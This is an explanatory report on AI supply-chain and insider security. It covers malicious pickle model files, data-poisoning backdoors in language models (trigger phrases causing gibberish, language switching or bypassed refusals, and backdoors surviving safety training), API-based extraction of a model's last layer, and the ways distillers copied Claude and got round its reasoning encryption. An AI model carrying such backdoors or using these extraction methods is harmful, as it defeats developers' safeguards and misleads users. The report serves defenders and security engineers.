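Researchers routinely download models to compare with their own, and these files can also contain malicious code. Many older files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, adopted pickle for saving weights.

A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. One instruction can fetch a function by name from any installed library, and another can call that function with values from the file. Programmers need this flexibility to restore complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker name the function that runs operating system commands and supply their own command. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone queries the model. The command has the same permissions as the researcher who opened the file, which on a training cluster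 may include access to checkpoints.

Application security engineers will know this flaw as insecure deserialisation, which has affected Java and PHP websites for years. They may be surprised that so many researchers think of a model as data and open one from a stranger as readily as they would open a spreadsheet.

The safetensors format, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without any instructions to execute. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers. The program that reads the file could still have a bug, as any image decoder could, but such a simple format leaves fewer places for one.

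Switching formats doesn't make the whole download safe. A model with an unusual design often comes with its own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user agrees. Training checkpoints also contain data besides the weights, such as the state of the training algorithm, so some teams still save them with pickle. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch loads only approved types of object from such files by default. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but researchers found a way to bypass it.

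### What scanners miss and signatures prove

A pickle scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for dangerous functions. If it works from a list of forbidden functions, it will miss any that aren't on the list, and Python has many indirect ways to start a program. A list of permitted functions is stricter, but it rejects some legitimate models.

A scanner may also handle a damaged file differently from Python. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face whose instructions broke off just after the harmful part. Hugging Face's scanner didn't flag them as dangerous, but Python executes instructions one at a time, so it would have run the attacker's code before reaching the damage.

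In model signing, the publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who trusts the publisher's key or identity can then check that the files haven't changed since. This would reveal whether an attacker had swapped the model on a download server or an insider had altered a checkpoint in storage.

A signed model can still be unsafe. A publisher can sign a malicious pickle file, or a model it unknowingly trained on poisoned data. An attacker who controls the publisher's release system can also obtain a valid signature, as happened with LiteLLM's package in October. A signature is more useful if it also covers a record of the code, dataset and earlier checkpoint used to make the model, because an investigator can then trace a fault to its source.

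### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

An attacker who can't alter the finished model may try to alter its training data. Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the assumption were right, poisoning would become harder as datasets grew.

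Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

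Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

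Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The team found the same pattern with two other backdoors. It continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned text. For the third backdoor, the closest of the three to what a real attacker might want, the team fine-tuned (trained further) an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

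It's uncertain how far the results apply to frontier models. The largest model in the study is many times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Anthropic itself stresses that the main result concerns simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. A secret loyalty that affects the model's judgement in many situations might take far more poisoned examples. The study also assumed that these examples were already in the dataset, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

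Fine-tuning data may offer an easier route, because the datasets are smaller and often come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors but say the practical risk is less well studied. Mercor is one such contractor. There is no public evidence that anyone altered its data, but an intruder who can copy a vendor's dataset may also be able to change it.

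### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A code scanner can recognise malware by the harmful instructions in the file, but a backdoored model has none. Its file contains numbers, just as a clean model's does, and the same legitimate program multiplies them. Training spreads the learnt behaviour across many weights, so an analyst usually can't identify one number as the trigger. Nor can the analyst compare the model with a clean copy, because it was poisoned during training and no clean copy exists. Even two clean training runs can end with different weights.

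Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, because the tester would have to enter the trigger by chance. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 100 quintillion sequences. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

Before training a model, machine-learning staff can search the data for rare phrases that recur in suspicious contexts. The gibberish in the 2025 study would be fairly easy to find this way, but fluent text that trains the model to behave badly would be harder to spot. Staff can also train the finished model further on clean data, although this may only weaken a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that backdoors they had planted could survive safety training.

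The same company's researchers then showed that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal calculations when a planted backdoor was active. But they had planted the backdoors themselves and knew what sort of misbehaviour to expect. The method also works only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying one before release, and no current test can show that a large model has no backdoor.

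### What a software security engineer can do on the first day

| What an attacker compromises | First-day work | Work that needs machine-learning colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code packages | Pin versions and hashes, set a cooldown, isolate the build system, rotate exposed secrets | Check that an updated library doesn't change training results |
| Model files | Block pickle files from outside, open unavoidable ones on an isolated machine, verify signatures | Find out which research tools still need pickle, and check that converted models give the same answers |
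| Training data | Restrict who can change datasets, record a hash and a source for each version, review vendors' security | Decide which text is suspicious, search for triggers, and tell a backdoor from an ordinary fault |

The engineer needs colleagues mainly to test package updates. To secure model files, they need to know how researchers work, but little of the mathematics. They can protect training data from unauthorised changes but may be unable to tell whether its contents are harmful, particularly when the data came from a public web page that was poisoned before the developer collected it.

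Good records of training data make a backdoor easier to investigate. For example, a colleague might notice that a model behaves strangely after a certain phrase. If the security engineer has kept the exact dataset and recorded where each document came from, the team can search for the phrase, identify who supplied the documents that contain it, and retrain the model without them.

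## Copying a model through its public interface

Stealing model weights or poisoning training data requires getting past the developer's defences, but copying a model through its API requires only an account. Conventional security offers few precedents for this, because the developer would welcome most of the copier's requests if they came from another customer. The closest is bank fraud, where a criminal's transfer uses the same system as everyone else's and often looks normal by itself.

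Model extraction recovers some of a model's weights, while distillation produces a second model that behaves like the first. Researchers have extracted only a small part of any commercial language model, but companies have distilled commercial models on a very large scale.

### How researchers extracted a layer for a few dollars

A language model picks its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. To compute the scores, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and multiplies this by a fixed matrix, the model's last layer. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. Meta's first Llama models, for example, score 32,000 tokens but have hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited this difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

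Suppose a model knows four words and its hidden vector has two numbers, *a* and *b*. The matrix turns them into scores as follows:

| Word | Score | Query 1 (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | Query 2 (*a* = 1, *b* = 3) | Query 3 (*a* = 3, *b* = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | *a* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | *b* | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sat | *a* + *b* | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | *a* − *b* | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the scores, not *a*, *b* or the formulas. The scores for query 3 are exactly twice those for query 1 minus those for query 2, and the scores for any further query would also be some combination of the columns for queries 1 and 2. Neither of these columns is a multiple of the other, so the four scores vary in two independent ways rather than the four that are possible. The attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

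Against a real model, the attacker sends more queries than the hidden vector has numbers and counts the independent columns. Rounding errors keep any column from being an exact combination of the others, so the researchers measured how much the scores varied in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation dropped to almost nothing. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, the drop came within one place of the right answer. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

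The same columns also reveal the matrix, though in scrambled form. In the example, the scores for queries 1 and 2 form a table that equals the true matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. More queries won't recover the true matrix, because different models can produce identical scores. For instance, doubling every number in the matrix and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged.

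Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are the scores after a standard conversion, for the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers set a "logit bias", an amount added to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to discourage an unwanted word. The researchers used the bias to push four unlikely tokens into the top five beside a common one. They measured each unlikely token's score relative to the common token's, subtracted the bias, and repeated this with the next four. Finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about a million queries at four scores per query.

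The attack was cheap on all five of the OpenAI models they tried:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

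OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five dimensions were right. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

Carlini and colleagues recovered only a model's last layer, which isn't enough to run the model. In the largest of the first Llama models, the last layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. They saw no obvious way to reach the other layers, because the calculations between layers aren't simple multiplications, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. Their result mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a deployed language model of this kind.

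OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests defences such as removing the logit bias, adding noise to the scores, or refusing requests that combine the bias with log-probabilities, a combination that made the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker can keep adjusting the bias until one token just overtakes another, which reveals the gap between their scores. An engineer who has secured web APIs will recognise the problem of harmless-looking options that reveal more than their designers intended.

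### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

AI developers routinely use distillation to train smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might have in a day or two.

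All three wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is useful for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot collected examples of data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

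Anthropic attributed the campaigns through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. The post doesn't include the underlying records or the three companies' side, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

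The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives these figures, which cover periods of different lengths:

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
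| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

Other developers report similar problems. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

The September warning from US agencies also covered Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost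 of the distilled data.

Part of the advisory's chronology is doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. China responded by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

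### Where bank fraud experience applies

Banks check a customer's identity before opening an account and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. Anthropic has similarly tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. But checking a customer's identity does little to show who is using the model if the customer is a reseller. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the distillers mostly went through proxy services that resell it. Anthropic says MiniMax built such a service itself, through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

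Investigators who have traced shell companies for a bank will find this work familiar. They may also know correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another bank's customers without knowing who they are. Similarly, when a cloud platform resells a model, the developer may not know who is using it.

Anti-fraud teams also look for links among accounts, such as a shared card, device or address, to find groups of "mule" accounts that pass stolen money along. An AI developer can map a proxy network in the same way. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts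 together.

Such links can mislead, because students at one university may share an internet address and colleagues may share a company card. Even an account used for distillation can serve several organisations. Some accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Payment records help because many of these accounts use stolen cards, stolen API keys or virtual cards, which are card numbers that exist only electronically. Fraud specialists will also recognise some of the behaviour. Card thieves often make small purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. Similarly, one distiller sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to get at its reasoning, before running a larger campaign with the ones that worked.

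Banks also learn about fraud from the owners of stolen cards, whose complaints give the fraud team confirmed cases for improving its detection. When a distiller pays with a valid card, there is no cardholder to complain. The developer may get no confirmation until a rival releases a suspiciously similar model, and even then it can't easily prove where that model's abilities came from.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account may send, so attackers can get around them by spreading requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A coding agent working for one programmer can easily send more than that.

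The NSA, CISA and the FBI therefore recommend watching the pattern of use as well as the amount. Their warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, heavy use for the subscription's price, and traffic on the scale of a large company. The distillers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which comparing use with price might reveal.

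### The price of a false alarm

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article from the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic's detector for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning raises false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. That is very good by the standards of fraud detection, but it can still mean many false alarms on a large service. The service in the earlier example produces a trillion tokens a day, which is a billion requests at 1,000 tokens an answer. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would block a million honest requests a day. If it also caught 90% of 3 million distillation requests, more than a quarter of its alarms would be false.

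An alarm about one request is weak grounds for closing an account, so a developer can block the request immediately and wait for more evidence before banning the account. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. It also sets stricter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers also pay it when a safeguard blocks their request by mistake, whereas a bank customer usually pays nothing when a card is wrongly declined.

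The agencies' advice to "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers can harm honest customers in a less visible way. A customer can complain about an error message but may never notice a slightly worse answer, and may rely on it. Few fraud specialists will have used a similar tactic, since a bank can't quietly show a suspect the wrong balance. Some distillers check the quality of the answers they collect, so they may notice the change sooner than an honest customer would.

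Incentives also differ, because fraud often costs a bank money directly, whereas a distiller may be a paying customer. Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. A fraud specialist at an AI developer may therefore have to persuade colleagues to refuse a large customer on suggestive but inconclusive evidence.

### Making the answers less useful for training

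Claude often reasons in writing before it answers, and distillers want this reasoning more than the answers. 许 describes an Anthropic test in which a model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after learning from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, and 71.8% after learning from summaries of it. Without the model's score before distillation, it's hard to tell how much it learnt from the summaries.

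Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version. The customer's software receives the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it left off. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around the encryption by saving the reference to the hidden reasoning, starting a new conversation, and getting Claude to turn the reasoning back into readable text.

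Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure. The API returns an error unless the encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Someone from the card industry would recognise the idea, because a chip card creates a new code for each purchase so that a thief can't reuse an old one. On the newest models, the reasoning also works only for the account that created it and accounts linked to it. This makes it harder for a distiller to keep using the same material from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

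The check also disrupts legitimate software that shortens long conversations or changes tools partway through. Developers have to change these programs or drop the earlier reasoning, which can make Claude's answers longer and more expensive. Anthropic therefore started with API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it had seen most of the abuse, and later applied the check to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

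Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the reduction refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers can still train on ordinary answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

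Some of the activity may have moved elsewhere. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fraud moves between banks in the same way, so banks share warnings about suspicious accounts and methods. Anthropic says it now shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

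### What distillation looks like from inside

An anti-fraud specialist has to learn what makes an answer valuable for training in order to tell distillation from heavy legitimate use. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims may send a million nearly identical requests, each with a different claim attached. A distiller may send just as many similar requests, but varies the task to cover as much of a skill as possible. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

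Distillers use such data in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, so the distiller collects long answers with the reasoning included. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, so the distiller may ask the stronger model to write problems or grade answers. A grade may be a single number, and someone who expects a thief to take large amounts of text may dismiss it as worthless.

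Many honest customers send requests that resemble attempts to copy a model. Companies compare models by running the same test questions thousands of times, teachers ask for step-by-step explanations, and software firms have one model grade another's work. The specialist therefore has to consider both the content of the requests and evidence about the accounts. A company whose request volume fits its size and whose requests contain its own business data is probably legitimate. A group of new accounts that all switch to a new model on the day of its release deserves a closer look.

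Even this combination can fail if the requests come from real people. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to them as the work of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar. The customers had ordinary reasons for asking, so a detector that examined only the wording of their requests would have found little. Anthropic needed evidence about the network of 5,380 accounts that carried the requests.

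A specialist can learn in a practical way by distilling a small model. They can choose an open model whose licence allows distillation, collect a few thousand of its answers on one skill, and train a smaller model on them. They can then compare their request log with that of an ordinary application. The exercise takes some programming but little mathematics, and it shows which requests were worth paying for.

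### Theft or ordinary competition?

Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic objects to distillation that is secret, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. It says that distillers get abilities for a fraction of the development cost, and that the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks don't carry over to the copy.

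Critics reply that American developers trained their own models on text from the web without asking most of the people who wrote it. Some engineers also object to the word "distillation". Strictly, distillation means training a second model on the first one's probabilities for every possible token, whereas these companies got only text to train on. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it accuses. In its February post, it used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

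The point about web scraping is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't excuse stolen cards, stolen API keys or false identities. "Theft" describes those well, but it is a less natural word for training on answers that a customer has paid for, because the developer still has its model and has lost an advantage over competitors. If a company bought access under its own name and trained a rival model on the answers, the developer's complaint would mainly be that the company broke the terms of service.

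SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct distillation. A fraud team can close an account opened with a stolen card, but a company that buys transcripts may not have an account.

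## The theft of Google's AI trade secrets and the vetting of staff

An employee can take the know-how behind a model without breaking in, because the company has already given them access, whereas someone who distils the model from outside sees only its answers. Insider risk is the danger that a person with such access will steal or leak information, or sabotage the company's work. The best-documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing trade secrets in January 2026.

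### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the hardware and the software. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, which cover the design of Google's TPUs, the machines that hold TPUs and GPUs, the software that divides work among thousands of chips, and a custom network card, but not model weights.

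These documents could help a competitor make many chips work as one computer. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). But an expert witness told the jury that nobody could replicate Google's system from them, though some would be valuable to competitors (Miller, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, 2026). Both claims may be right, since a design document can help a rival avoid some failed experiments without containing everything its authors knew.

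### How the files left

Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he moved 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government based its case on 105 of them.

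The first ordinary control was on access. Prosecutors said Google showed the trade secrets only to staff who needed them for their work. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Either way, Ding's job gave him a reason to read the documents.

The next safeguard was Google's data loss prevention software, which monitors files leaving the company. But a Google security manager testified that pasting the text had stripped out the information that identified it as Google's (Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Enterprise security staff know this weakness. Two remedies are to block personal cloud accounts on work devices and to count each employee's uploads, whatever they contain. The Wire China reports that Ding uploaded 129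 files on the first day, which might have stood out in such a count.

A cap on outgoing data, like the one Anthropic uses to protect model weights, would hardly have slowed him. Even if the PDFs averaged 2 megabytes each, he could have sent all 1,255 over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in under six hours.

Google's employment agreement also banned outside work that competed with its business, but the company relied on staff to disclose it. In June 2022, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China and helped the company look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI clusters, and he had not told Google about either the Rongshu role or Zhisuan.

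### The case that Google closed too soon

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Google's automatic restrictions on the network access of staff travelling there didn't prevent the upload, but the company's security team noticed it. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some held information about employees, which made the team suspect that Ding planned to leave and recruit colleagues.

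A Google investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was 1 a.m. in China, and the investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case.

Google's door records showed Ding at work in California that day, because a former intern had scanned his badge for him. Google had an alarm, the "Impossible Location Signal", for mismatches between where someone badges in and where they log on. Prosecutors didn't say in the indictment whether it went off. A camera at the entrance had filmed the intern, but investigators didn't check the footage until three weeks later.

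On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. The company suspended his access, searched the logs of his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The investigator would probably have found them on 8 December if he had searched all of Ding's uploads instead of only the recent ones.

The delay gave Ding time to prepare to leave. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, so he had already signed the statement by then. He resigned on 26 December and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

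### A theft without a proven state

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Ding had courted customers linked to the Chinese state in the autumn of 2023, but Chhabria said at a hearing in June that it was very hard to infer from this what Ding had intended when he took the files months earlier.

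The defence also stressed that Ding had never sold or shared the documents. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three related entities. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the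 five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The trial also gave security staff a reason to keep access lists short and labels consistent. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the defence used Google's access lists and labels to argue that the company had not done so. The argument failed, but a company with looser controls might lose on this point.

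### What developers do about insiders

A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing against Ding. He had a master's degree from the University of Southern California and had worked for two well-known American chip firms. The Wire China dates his first messages with a recruiter in China to August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. Developers therefore need to keep assessing the risk that employees pose after hiring them, and several are building teams to do this.

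Constantin summarises a Financial Times report of November 2026 on AI companies' internal security methods. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 its head of corporate security has been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

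These accounts describe what the companies have set up but contain little evidence of how well it works. Meta's building should stop a curious colleague from another department, but it wouldn't stop someone in Ding's position, who belonged to the team whose secrets he took.

Anthropic said in the securities filing for its stock market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had also targeted it and that it expected more. It was reporting something that had already happened, though companies also use such filings to list anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic didn't say how many applicants there were or who sent them.

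Ordinary recruitment checks can catch many false identities. An employer can compare the applicant's face with an identity document, meet them in person, and check that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed. It should also find referees' contact details itself. Prosecutors said Ding gave MiraclePlus a Gmail address in the name of a Google vice-president and answered the company's messages himself. The day before a reference call was due, he installed a program that changes a speaker's voice. It is unclear whether the call took place, but a call through Google's main number would have reached the real vice-president.

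### Analysts, counterintelligence officers and investigators

*Insider-risk analysts* look for combinations of small warning signs. Uploading files to a personal account, spending months abroad and resigning suddenly all have innocent explanations, but together they justify a closer look. Analysts also set up routine checks, such as reviewing a departing employee's file transfers over the previous year. Many banks and defence contractors already have insider-risk teams.

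*Counterintelligence* specialists, including former FBI and CIA officers, know how foreign services find and approach people. An approach may look like a job offer or a paid lecture, or it may be a threat to relatives. Anthropic warns in its filing that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A counterintelligence officer can brief employees before they travel and be someone they trust enough to tell about an approach. In Ding's case, such an officer would have recognised his application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the schemes through which China rewards experts who bring knowledge from abroad.

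Intelligence officers may have to get used to a different standard of proof, because they often act on suspicion, whereas a company that dismisses someone may have to defend its decision in court. Chhabria's ruling shows that even when an employee steals trade secrets and later seeks Chinese state customers, a court may not accept that the theft was meant to help China.

*Corporate investigators* establish what happened by preserving logs and devices, interviewing people and checking their answers. The day after the Beijing conference, MiraclePlus published a profile of Ding that named his company and described his work at Google. An investigator who searched for his name in Chinese two weeks later, before the video call, might have found the profile.

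### What makes AI developers harder to protect

AI research developed through open sharing. Google researchers published the 2017 paper that led to today's language models, and researchers inside a company still work faster when they can read one another's designs and results. Someone from a defence agency is used to giving people only the information their task requires, but a researcher often can't predict which colleague's experiment will be useful. A developer might reasonably restrict a few valuable training methods and leave most other work open. The draft SL5 standard goes further by sorting staff into formal sensitivity tiers.

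The workforce is also international. Government agencies can usually limit secret work to citizens with security clearances, but an AI developer that did this would lose many of its researchers. US employment law generally forbids companies from treating staff differently because of their national origin.

Staff can carry some of the most valuable knowledge in their heads, without copying any files. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that once a person had left the job, the rules applied to the documents but not to knowledge. He was partly right, because people may take their general skills to a new employer. A trade secret can remain protected even if someone has memorised it, but proving that they used it is much harder than finding 1,255 PDFs in their account.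 Participants in RAND's workshop raised a similar worry about ideas short enough to leak through an overheard call, which separate meeting rooms may help prevent. A developer can also protect what its staff remember by giving them good reasons to stay.

### The costs of watching staff

Software that reads every note on a work laptop could have caught Ding's method, but it would also have read his private notes. The same Notes app held his summary of a self-help book and advice to himself about getting on with people. Counting uploads is less intrusive, and a developer could require a second person's approval before an analyst opens the contents. The approval rule would also limit the analysts, who could do a lot of damage if a foreign service recruited one of them.

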